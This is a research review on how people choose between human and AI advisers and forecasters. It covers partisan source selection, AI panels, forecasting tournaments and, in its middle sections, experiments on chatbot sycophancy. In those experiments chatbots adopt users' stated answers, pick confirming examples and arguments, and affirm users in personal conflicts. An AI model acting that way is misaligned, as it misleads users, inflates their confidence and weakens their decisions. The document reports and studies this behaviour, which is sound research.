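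In Jaquiery and Yeung's Oxford experiments, feedback helped people find the more accurate adviser because every question counted the same. Economic forecasts are often more like the gambles. The renter might learn to trust a forecaster who says every month that mortgage rates will barely move, because that forecast is usually nearly right, even though it will miss the jump that ruins her budget.

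In the experiment by Herold and colleagues in Helsinki, people could also change sources after good or bad results. Participants saw successes and failures from real stock-price predictions by ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, from human predictions, or from simulated dice. The researchers had recorded which result followed each run of eight. Most runs had been followed sometimes by a success and sometimes by a failure, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that they had judged well and others that they had judged badly.

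This experiment did not find that people abandoned AI sources faster than human ones after a disappointment, though it should have had some chance of detecting such a difference. However, the feedback was about participants' own decisions on when to rely on a prediction, so those who heard they had done badly could have blamed themselves and kept their source. Participants also reacted similarly to winning streaks by AI and by humans, whereas they strongly expected streaks with dice to end.

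### AI as the neutral source

Marks and colleagues found that people often choose sources based on the sources' politics, even for tasks unrelated to politics. An AI system that seems to belong to neither side might weaken this habit. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports three studies of how people choose sources when AI is also available.

In the first study, a nationally representative sample of 1,054 American adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In the second, 284 people earned money for checking political facts accurately. They chose AI over sources from the opposing party (d = 0.47) and, less strongly, over sources from their own party (d = 0.23), although they recognised that all the sources were equally competent. In the third, 277 people classified shapes, a task unrelated to politics. They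 preferred AI to sources from the opposing party (d = 0.19) but not to sources from their own.

The researchers fitted a model of the decision process to these choices and concluded that people accumulated reasons against the partisan advisers while deciding, rather than favouring AI from the start. This suggests that many people see their own side's bias and would prefer to avoid it, which is encouraging for anyone worried about partisan shopping.

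Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, found nearly the opposite. They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts, each with a news headline. In this conjoint experiment, several features of the posts varied at random at the same time, including the source (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News") and whether the headline favoured Republicans, Democrats or neither. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read. The table shows how often people picked a post from each kind of source.

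| Source of the post | More trustworthy | Preferred to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the opposing side | 40% | 42% |

People did not clearly prefer AI News to the opposing side's outlet, and the small gap in reading preferences could easily be due to chance. The result was the same for divisive subjects such as abortion, for calmer ones such as infrastructure, and among people who generally trusted AI.

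The like-minded outlet's lead over AI News partly reflects other differences between their posts. Fox never carried a headline favouring Democrats, and MSNBC never carried one favouring Republicans, but AI News carried every kind. AI News also never had a human author, and having one raised a post's chances by about 10 points. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers put the like-minded outlet's lead at 15 points for trust and 8 for reading.

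Both sets of results can be right, because the AI had a different role and different competitors in each study. In the fact-checking study, people were choosing an adviser, could earn money for correct answers, and had only partisans as alternatives to the AI. In the headline experiment, they were choosing between publishers and gained nothing from accuracy. The instructions said AI News worked "without any human intervention", and people could reasonably doubt that an outlet with no reporters would know much. CBS News, which Americans generally place near the political centre, also did better than AI News, so looking neutral wasn't enough to put AI News ahead.

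Neither team tested these explanations, but the explanations suggest different predictions about how people respond to forecasts. A voter who asks a chatbot who will win the next election is more like the fact-checkers, while one who scrolls past a headline about an AI system's prediction is more like the people who avoided AI News.

The data from Zoizner and colleagues could come close to a direct test, because headlines of every slant appeared at random under both AI News and CBS News. If a friendly headline raised the appeal of AI News more than that of CBS, people would be more willing to accept messages they like from AI than from humans. However, the headlines weren't forecasts, and partisans may believe a friendly headline because it fits what they already know rather than because they want it to be true.

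In a fact-checking experiment reported by the University of Florida, partisans found a fact-check less credible when it corrected negative information about the other party. This bias was significantly weaker when the fact-check was labeled as coming from AI or a crowd of users than when it came from human experts. Fact-checks by humans and AI together reduced the bias mainly among people who strongly believed that AI is fair and error-free.

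The most worrying of the invented groups in the earlier table of weights favoured welcome forecasts only when they came from AI. This experiment points the other way, at least for fact-checks, since people were more even-handed with AI. But it measured how credible people found a message and didn't ask them to choose between a human and an AI system that contradicted each other.

Not everyone may see AI as neutral. In a two-country experiment using posts about subjects such as climate change, vaccines and taxes, AI fact-checking worked mostly for progressives, according to the University of Colorado (2026). Zoizner and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems' answers often lean left, although people tend to overlook such biases. Conservatives who do notice them may treat a chatbot as another political opponent.

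### Second opinions and panels

When two sources disagree, a person can pick the one she likes or treat the disagreement as a warning that either might be wrong. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested how people use such a warning. The AI in their experiments only judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, so it is primitive by 2026 standards, but the participants' reactions to disagreement are still informative.

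In the first experiment, 428 people judged reviews with the AI's help, and some also saw another person's opinion of each review. Those who did were less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy didn't change significantly, but they took longer to decide and were more confident in their correct decisions.

A second opinion from a weaker source often misleads when it contradicts a stronger one. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of reviews and the other person about 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 38% of reviews, and the AI is right in 63% of those cases. Someone who rejects the AI's answer whenever the two disagree therefore gives up more right answers than wrong ones. Lu and colleagues similarly suspected that the second opinions helped little because they so often contradicted the AI when it was right.

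In the second experiment, with 516 people, some heard that the second opinion came from another AI model. The label made no difference, so people were responding to the opinion itself rather than its source. This agrees with Himmelstein and Budescu's findings on how people revised geopolitical forecasts. In *People trust human nurses more than AI*, Dolan (2026) found a similar result for health advice. People found a nurse more credible than AI, but the nature of the advice often mattered more than its source.

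The third experiment let 336 people decide whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong AI advice less often, in some cases without rejecting more of the right advice. This happened only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may also differ from those who don't. Someone shopping for a forecast would ask for a second opinion when she disliked the first, but these participants had no reason to prefer that a film review be positive or negative.

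Uninformative agreement can sway people who get advice from AI, much as it did in the calorie experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system that combined its assessments of an image and a list of attributes. Some participants saw the two assessments separately. The researchers predicted that seeing them separately would help most when they conflicted, because the conflict would prompt people to rely less on the combined advice. The prediction failed, and the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

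Seeing the assessments separately changed behaviour mainly when they agreed. In those cases, participants followed correct advice 80% of the time instead of 71%, but overruled wrong advice only 25% of the time instead of 37.5%. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Participants did slightly better overall, by 0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5 = 3.8 points, only because this AI was right often enough that following it more helped. With an AI that was right half the time, the same change in behaviour would have made them do worse.

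Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI systems. Participants predicted from short profiles whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, read each AI's prediction with an explanation, and answered again. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, about as often as the better human guessers.

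People with three AI advisers were more accurate than people with one, but people with five were no more accurate than those with three. Participants relied too much on panels that largely agreed. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while a wide split confused people and led them to use the advice badly. In a second study, giving the three AIs a more human manner made them seem more useful in some tasks but on average didn't make people conform more.

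If the AIs' errors were independent, a perfectly rational person would consider only the size of the majority's lead. A majority with a lead of one, whether 2–1 or 3–2, would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. A majority with a lead of three, whether 3–0 or 4–1, would be right 93% of the time. So people have good reason to trust a near-unanimous panel, and a 3–2 split shouldn't leave them worse informed than a single AI would.

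But the AIs in this experiment weren't independent, because they all learned from the same 500 examples. In the extreme case where they all made the same mistakes, a panel of five would always be unanimous but right only 70% of the time. That may explain why larger panels didn't help and why trusting a unanimous panel was risky. Five commercial chatbots that have read much the same text could mislead the renter in the same way. If they split, she can always find one that predicts low rates. Tsuchiya and Baba couldn't observe this kind of source shopping, because their participants had no preferred answer.

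### Sharing the decision or sharing the reasons

A person can also like a source because it reasons the way she does, even if it reaches a different conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement in reasoning from agreement in conclusion. Its 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children.

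Three chatbots answered each dilemma. For a participant who put caring for others ahead of achievement, one chatbot recommended keeping the family time because being present is how a parent cares. A second gave the same recommendation, but because refusing the promotion now would leave her free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the extra money would help her care for her family. Participants chose which chatbot they would rather ask for advice.

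They picked the chatbot that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their decision and reasons 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. An even split would have been 33% each. The reasons-only chatbot led the one that shared both by 8.3 points (p = 0.006) and the one that shared only the decision by 10.1 points (p = 0.002). The ranges calculated from those p-values are about 2 to 14 points for the first lead and about 4 to 16 for the second. The other two chatbots were too close together to rank.

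The most popular chatbot recommended the decision that participants supposedly didn't favour, which seems to count against source shopping. Some participants may have wanted to hear the opposing case from an adviser who understood what they cared about. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and a parent who values her family above her career may still want the promotion. If she were source shopping, the third chatbot would have been ideal, because it gave her the answer she wanted and a reason she could be proud of. Asking participants what they hoped to do before showing them the replies would have distinguished between these explanations.

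The preference weakened when participants considered using the same chatbots for new tasks. The balance then shifted 12.9 points towards the chatbot that shared both decision and reasons and away from the one that shared only the reasons (p = 0.001), though participants did not consistently favour any of the three. Participants could also reject all three, and 12% did so when the chatbot would only give advice, compared with 38% when it would act on their behalf.

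## Experiments with chatbots that lean towards the user

Most of the AI advisers in those experiments gave the same advice whatever the user hoped or believed. A real chatbot's answer depends partly on what the user types, so a renter who wants to hear 6.5% may get that answer without visibly changing sources.

### How one chatbot can give several answers

A chatbot may adopt the view the user has stated. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions that endorsed one of the answers. Half the time the sentence endorsed a wrong answer to a question the model got right by itself, and half the time it endorsed the right answer to a question the model got wrong. When the endorsement came from the user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21% of the time. But Opus 5 also accepted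 an answer from a source described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that models mostly give too much weight to whatever appears in the conversation, rather than seeking the user's approval. The models followed a user's wrong answer about as often when the instructions said only a private grader would see the reply. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. If forecasts work the same way, a renter who says she hopes for 6.5% but also pastes in Fannie Mae's 7.5% should get an answer closer to 7.5%.

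A chatbot can also slant an answer through the arguments it selects, and the wording of the question affects that selection. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 questions with no correct answer to six models. When the user asked for the case for one side, all six argued at almost full strength for whichever side the user chose. When the user instead mentioned a leaning and asked for help thinking through a policy question, three models mostly followed that leaning, two reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, and Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. A user who wants agreement can therefore ask for one side's arguments or pick a model that tends to follow the user's leaning.

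Chatbots sometimes slant their replies against the user. Pradhan and colleagues first made each model pick a side on every question. When the user leaned the other way, 46% of replies gave one-sided criticism of the user's position, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model.

Asking a chatbot the same question again can also produce a different answer. Suppose its forecasts of the mortgage rate vary around 7.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The lowest of five forecasts will average about 6.8%. A renter who keeps the lowest has shopped within a single source, and all five forecasts share any average error the chatbot makes.

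### Examples that always fit

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. People who suspected "increasing even numbers" mostly tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted their guess. The rule was just "increasing numbers", so these sets always fitted it too, and people could not learn from them that their guess was wrong.

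In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supply sets of three numbers. The 557 online participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot then showed them another set and they answered again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Different groups used chatbots with different instructions.

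| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Examples that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Examples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. It could mislead people without giving them any false examples, because an example such as 8, 10, 12 obeys the true rule.

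Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. Another group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking but given no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This was more than with the ordinary chatbot, though the difference could be due to chance.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would be misled if she took the chatbot's examples for a fair sample. Suppose many people each think it 60% likely that mortgage rates will end below 7%. In the model, people state a hypothesis in proportion to their belief, so 60% of them tell the chatbot "below" and 40% tell it "above". The chatbot then produces evidence as if the stated hypothesis were true. After enough evidence, each person is nearly certain of the hypothesis she stated. The average belief is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing. But if 60%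 was the true chance, each person's expected Brier score has worsened from 0.24 to 0.48.

The harm in this model comes from treating the evidence the chatbot selects as independent, and it occurs even though nobody hopes for low rates or favours evidence she likes. Participants in the calorie experiments similarly trusted opinions that agreed only because they weren't independent.

The experiment doesn't show that people would have done better without a chatbot, because every group had one. The random examples were also an unusually helpful comparison. A set such as 40, 8, 22 rules out most wrong guesses, and few human advisers would offer it. The ordinary chatbot may have produced 8, 10, 12 only because those numbers are a natural example of what the participant had described.

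### Attitudes, quarrels and diagnoses

Two other teams studied opinions that people care about more than number rules. Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people talk to chatbots about divisive political issues. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use such a chatbot again. However, the effects on attitudes came from chatbots that the researchers had made especially agreeable or disagreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* notes that standard models had no effect on attitudes.

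Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people's conduct in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In two preregistered studies with 1,604 people, participants either read about a conflict and an AI's reply to it, or discussed a conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. The AI either affirmed the participant's actions or did not. People who got the affirming version were more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more and rated it as less biased.

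The comparison group affects what this result means. Suppose people rate their willingness to apologise at 4 out of 7 whether they consult nobody or an affirming chatbot, and at 5 if they consult a critical chatbot. The experiment would find a one-point gap between the chatbots, though the affirming one had changed nothing. In the study with written conflicts, the critical replies followed what most people thought of the conflict, so the experiment compares flattery with something like a frank outside opinion. That comparison suits people who would otherwise have asked a sensible friend, but not people who would have asked nobody.

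In *What's the Difference?*, an experiment on self-diagnosis by Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for a described patient, received a scripted AI recommendation and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement made them more confident, but contradiction barely lowered their confidence. A mistaken user is therefore much less likely to change her mind if a chatbot agrees with her than if it contradicts her. The participants were mostly acquaintances of the researchers judging imaginary patients, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how people worried about their own symptoms would respond.

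### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

The broadest experiment on sycophancy had the least alarming results. In March 2026, for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn at random from a set of 30. These included splitting money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, giving money to a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Most involved real money.

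Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards forecasting "larger gains" or "losses or small gains". For about a third of their decisions, they then chose without any chat. For another third, they first talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. For the rest, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

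Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the participant's side. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, where we might have expected them to move apart if people took its arguments at face value. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

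| Compared with no chat | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments supporting the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in the gap between their confidence | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Change in error on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

The last three rows are in standard deviations. The confidence row compares how sure the two groups were that the best answer lay above a set point on the scale.

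The encouraging chatbot removed nearly all of the convergence, which shows that sycophancy affects people. It left the two groups' choices about as far apart as if they had not chatted, but made them more confident in their opposite views. That partly reconciles this experiment with Batista and Griffiths, who measured confidence and found that flattery inflated it. The encouraging chatbot's benefit for accuracy is doubtful, because it shrinks to 0.04 and could be due to chance once the analysis adjusts for differences between people and between tasks.

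Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot. Of these, 82.3% predicted that it would push choices apart. Choices actually converged, and only 10.0% predicted a convergence at least that large. The survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy just beforehand, which may have made them more pessimistic.

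### The stock market forecast

One of the 30 tasks was to forecast what $100 in the S&P 500 would be worth after three years, with no payment for accuracy. It belongs to a group of five financial tasks in which the ordinary chatbot brought choices closer together by 0.15 standard deviations (standard error 0.09), an effect on the edge of statistical significance. Pricing two bags of coffee was the only one of the 30 tasks with any statistical sign that choices moved apart.

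The stock forecast alone provides little evidence. About 500 people did each task, split between three conditions and two leanings, which implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.4 standard deviations for a single task. With that much error, one task could easily fail to detect an effect of the average size, or a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

Another forecasting task did have a right answer. Participants predicted a company's earnings from a formula that combined the company's trend with the market's, and received $3 if they came within $3,000 of the correct figure. Across the seven tasks with right answers, including this one, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on average. However, a chatbot that can apply a formula can't necessarily predict share prices or mortgage rates.

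### Do users discount the flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and correct for it. In their model, two users start with different beliefs, and a chatbot shifts its own estimate towards whichever side each user favours. In the earlier example of two renters, one guessed 6.6% and the other 7.4%. If the chatbot's own estimate is 7.1% and it shifts this by 0.2 points, it gives the first renter 6.9% and the second 7.3%.

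If both renters know about the shift, they work out that the chatbot's estimate is 7.1%. Averaging it equally with their own guesses gives them 6.85% and 7.25%, which narrows the gap between them from 0.8 points to 0.4. If they take the chatbot's answers at face value, they end up at 6.75% and 7.35%, and the gap still shrinks to 0.6 points.

So convergence doesn't prove that users discount the flattery. An ordinary sycophantic chatbot that still passes on some of what it knows can bring users' guesses closer together even if the users don't notice the slant. Naive users' guesses move further apart only if the chatbot's answers to them differ by more than their original guesses did, which in this example would take a shift of more than 0.4 points. A chatbot that only repeated each renter's guess would leave the gap unchanged.

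The better evidence for discounting comes from people's experience with AI. Choices converged by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI tools at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, a statistically significant difference. Regular users may have learned to expect flattery, but they may also be better at getting useful information out of a chatbot, and they found the conversations more useful than other participants did.

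Flattery from a chatbot may influence people even when they notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). But Pradhan and colleagues cite evidence that telling users a system is sycophantic changes their opinion of it without reliably reducing its influence on them.

These experiments were also short. Participants talked to the chatbot for about three minutes per decision, and each of their several conversations was about something new. A renter may discuss the same house with the same chatbot for months. Chatbots often become more sycophantic when they have earlier interactions to draw on, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). The results for weekly users suggest that general experience with chatbots does no harm, but they don't show what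 happens when someone keeps returning to one question.

### Whether people want more of it

If users preferred the most flattering chatbot, companies would have a reason to build it. After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how useful and enjoyable it had been and whether they wanted the same chatbot again. On five-point scales, participants rated the encouraging version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

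This result may differ from those of the other teams, whose participants rated sycophantic chatbots more highly, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that didn't affirm the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with a more flattering one. People may prefer roughly the amount of agreement that ordinary chatbots already give to either less or more.

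Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy had not risen since 2024. This check covers only the first reply, so it would miss a model that gives in when the user objects.

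The experiment's main limitation as evidence on source shopping is that participants leaned towards an answer without necessarily hoping it was true. They also couldn't discard an unwelcome answer by opening a new chat or switching to another company's chatbot. The experiment shows that a mildly flattering adviser can still help people who have to listen to it for a few minutes.

### Managers forecast Nvidia's share price

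*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) summarises an experiment reported in the *Harvard Business Review*. More than 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone forecast again.

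The managers who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones, and the discussion group's were more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

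The evidence on accuracy is weaker than one might expect from 300 participants, because they all forecast the same share over the same month. If Nvidia's price had ended well above everyone's forecasts, the same $5.11 would have made the ChatGPT group more accurate. No group forecast twice without consulting anybody, so the experiment shows how the effects of ChatGPT and colleagues differ, but not how much of the difference comes from each.

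Discussion also had a built-in advantage, because several people pooling their forecasts get some of the benefit of averaging, while a manager alone with ChatGPT gets only one other opinion. The version of ChatGPT they used had no live market data, so it had less information about that month's market than a chatbot with web search would.

ChatGPT may have raised the forecasts without flattering anyone. The researchers' explanations include its tendency to extend past trends, the impression its detailed answers made on executives, and the absence of colleagues who might have made the executives more cautious. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extrapolate recent returns on individual shares, although these returns tend to reverse, and that the models' forecasts are too optimistic and their ranges too narrow.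 An investor betting on a fall in Nvidia shares would have got much the same forecast as one who owned them. To detect flattery, researchers would have to compare what ChatGPT told managers who had expected a rise with what it told those who had expected a fall.

This kind of error also wouldn't show up in the measure that Conlon and Schwardmann used. If every manager moved towards the same over-optimistic price, their forecasts would converge while getting worse. Averaging the forecasts wouldn't remove the error, just as it wouldn't for a crowd of shoppers who all want the same outcome.

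### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

Partisans can also shop between chatbots. Users of the social network X can put questions to Grok, which its developer has promoted as "not woke", or to the more neutral Perplexity. Early research by Renault and colleagues (2025) suggests that Republicans on X tend to ask Grok for fact-checks.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested how much a chatbot's politics matters to its users. They built two versions of a chatbot on GPT-5.1. One took a left-leaning perspective and searched outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*, and the other took a right-leaning perspective and searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, then checked four with each version and rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose which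 version to use.

Participants' trust in false headlines fell and their trust in true ones rose, whether or not the chatbot shared their politics. Just seeing the headlines a second time probably wouldn't have moved trust in opposite directions. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, which gained less trust when the chatbot was politically distant too.

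This is reassuring for people who pick a like-minded chatbot, as long as both versions usually reach the right verdict. Participants did not reliably notice when a chatbot failed to do so. He and colleagues found that people also changed their ratings after incorrect or inconclusive answers.

Users can more easily get the answer they prefer when they ask a chatbot for a forecast than when they ask it to check a fact. Fox News and *The Guardian* may differ in tone, but both will usually report the same election result, so chatbots that search either one can agree on it. Before the election, one chatbot could find commentators who expect a Republican win, while the other could find commentators who expect a Democratic one. A voter who picked the like-minded chatbot could then get a preferred forecast that cites several real sources.

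## Forecasting tournaments and platforms with AI forecasts

People who choose a forecast because they prefer it, such as a voter who picks the like-minded chatbot or a renter who picks the lowest predicted mortgage rate, lose more when the forecast they pass over is accurate. Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy. Organisers publish questions about future events, collect probabilities from people and AI systems, and score them after the events. Most entrants want only a high score, so the results are evidence of how much people lose by source shopping, but hardly any evidence of how often they do it.

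### How accurate AI forecasters are

Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate in tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied, and researchers use them as the benchmark for human skill. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on ForecastBench, a continually updated test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of each score comes from questions that a program generates from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, and half from questions on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar platforms.

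The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, there would still be a 41% chance of it finishing at least this far behind them. The corresponding figure for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind is 14% to 16%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, and the researchers projected a tie for November.

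Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reported that the superforecasters still ranked first overall in early July, with 69.3 on the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always answering 50% scores 50 on this index and perfect foresight scores 100. A score of 69.3 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.094.

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in doubting ForecastBench's results, but some of its objections are reasonable. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions from the AI forecasts, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. With new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually score well by luck. Many of the questions also favour whoever can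 process the most data.

Scores on the market questions are also hard to interpret because the AI systems are given the current market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 forecasts, found that no entrant had beaten the market prices by 11 August 2026, after adjusting for the number of entrants. A system that repeats a good market's price will score well without any judgement of its own. This needn't matter to someone who only wants an accurate forecast, but she can learn little from the score about how the system will do on questions without a market.

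Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids an outdated human baseline by giving people and AI systems, or bots, the same questions over the same months. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the questions, and the organisers hide these answers from the bots. The opposing team is the ten bots that did best on the other questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

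The teams' score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The table shows the scores from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
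|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, but bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring.

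In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the averages were close because the bots often won by larger margins. Someone who judged the teams by counting wins would have thought the professionals clearly better. In the experiments with repeated gambles, people learned to trust advisers by counting wins.

Other results from the second half of 2026 agree with these. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, on 20 August, and that AI systems soon held five of the top ten places. Alexander concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Most of these systems are specialised, and he estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind them.

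The general public fell behind earlier. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the median member of the public dropped from second on ForecastBench in late 2024 to 22nd by October 2025.

How AI compares with subject experts is less certain, because the tournaments mostly compare it with forecasting specialists. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a research review from the US think tank IFP, suggested that the best forecasters were about 10% more accurate than experts without forecasting training, though the difference was not statistically significant in the fairest comparison it found. If that is right, AI systems that match the best forecasters should be at least as accurate as most experts on similar questions. A mortgage economist might still do better at forecasting rates a year ahead, since most ForecastBench questions with known outcomes so far have been about the near future.

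Tournament bots also get different prompts from the ones chatbot users write. Metaculus's own bots receive a neutral question, a summary of the news and an instruction to describe how each outcome could happen, with no hint of which answer would be welcome. A renter who says she hopes for 6.5% may get a worse forecast from the same model.

### What a shopper gives up

The earlier symmetry argument also applies to probabilities. When two shoppers with opposite hopes choose between a person's forecast and an AI system's, they pick different ones, so their average Brier score is the average of the two sources' scores.

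If the AI averages 0.10 and the human source 0.12, the shoppers average 0.11, which is 0.01 worse than always following the AI. If the human source averages 0.20, they do 0.05 worse. The shoppers always do worse than the AI by half the gap between the two sources, so they get only half the benefit when the AI improves.

By this measure, someone who chooses between a superforecaster and a top AI system by which forecast they hope is true loses almost no accuracy. The habit still pushes their beliefs in one direction. If the two forecasts differ by 10 percentage points on average, someone who always takes the higher probability ends up 5 points above the average of the two. Few people choose between those two sources, though. More often the choice is between a chatbot and a columnist, a colleague or an estate agent, and the gap in accuracy may then be large.

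### People who forecast with an AI's help

People can also use an AI system to improve their own forecasts. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, including Tetlock, tested this in a preregistered experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a chatbot. One group's chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo and was instructed to reason as superforecasters do. A second group's chatbot ran on the same model but was instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. The control group got an older, weaker model that offered no numerical forecasts.

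People using either GPT-4 assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Excluding one question that distorted these figures, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the assistants made the crowd less accurate by making its members' forecasts more alike.

A deliberately bad assistant may have helped because it still gave facts and a rough sense of scale to people who would otherwise have guessed wildly. With only six questions, a different set could have produced a different result. Each participant had only one assistant. If people could have consulted both assistants and followed whichever they preferred, some of the gain might have disappeared.

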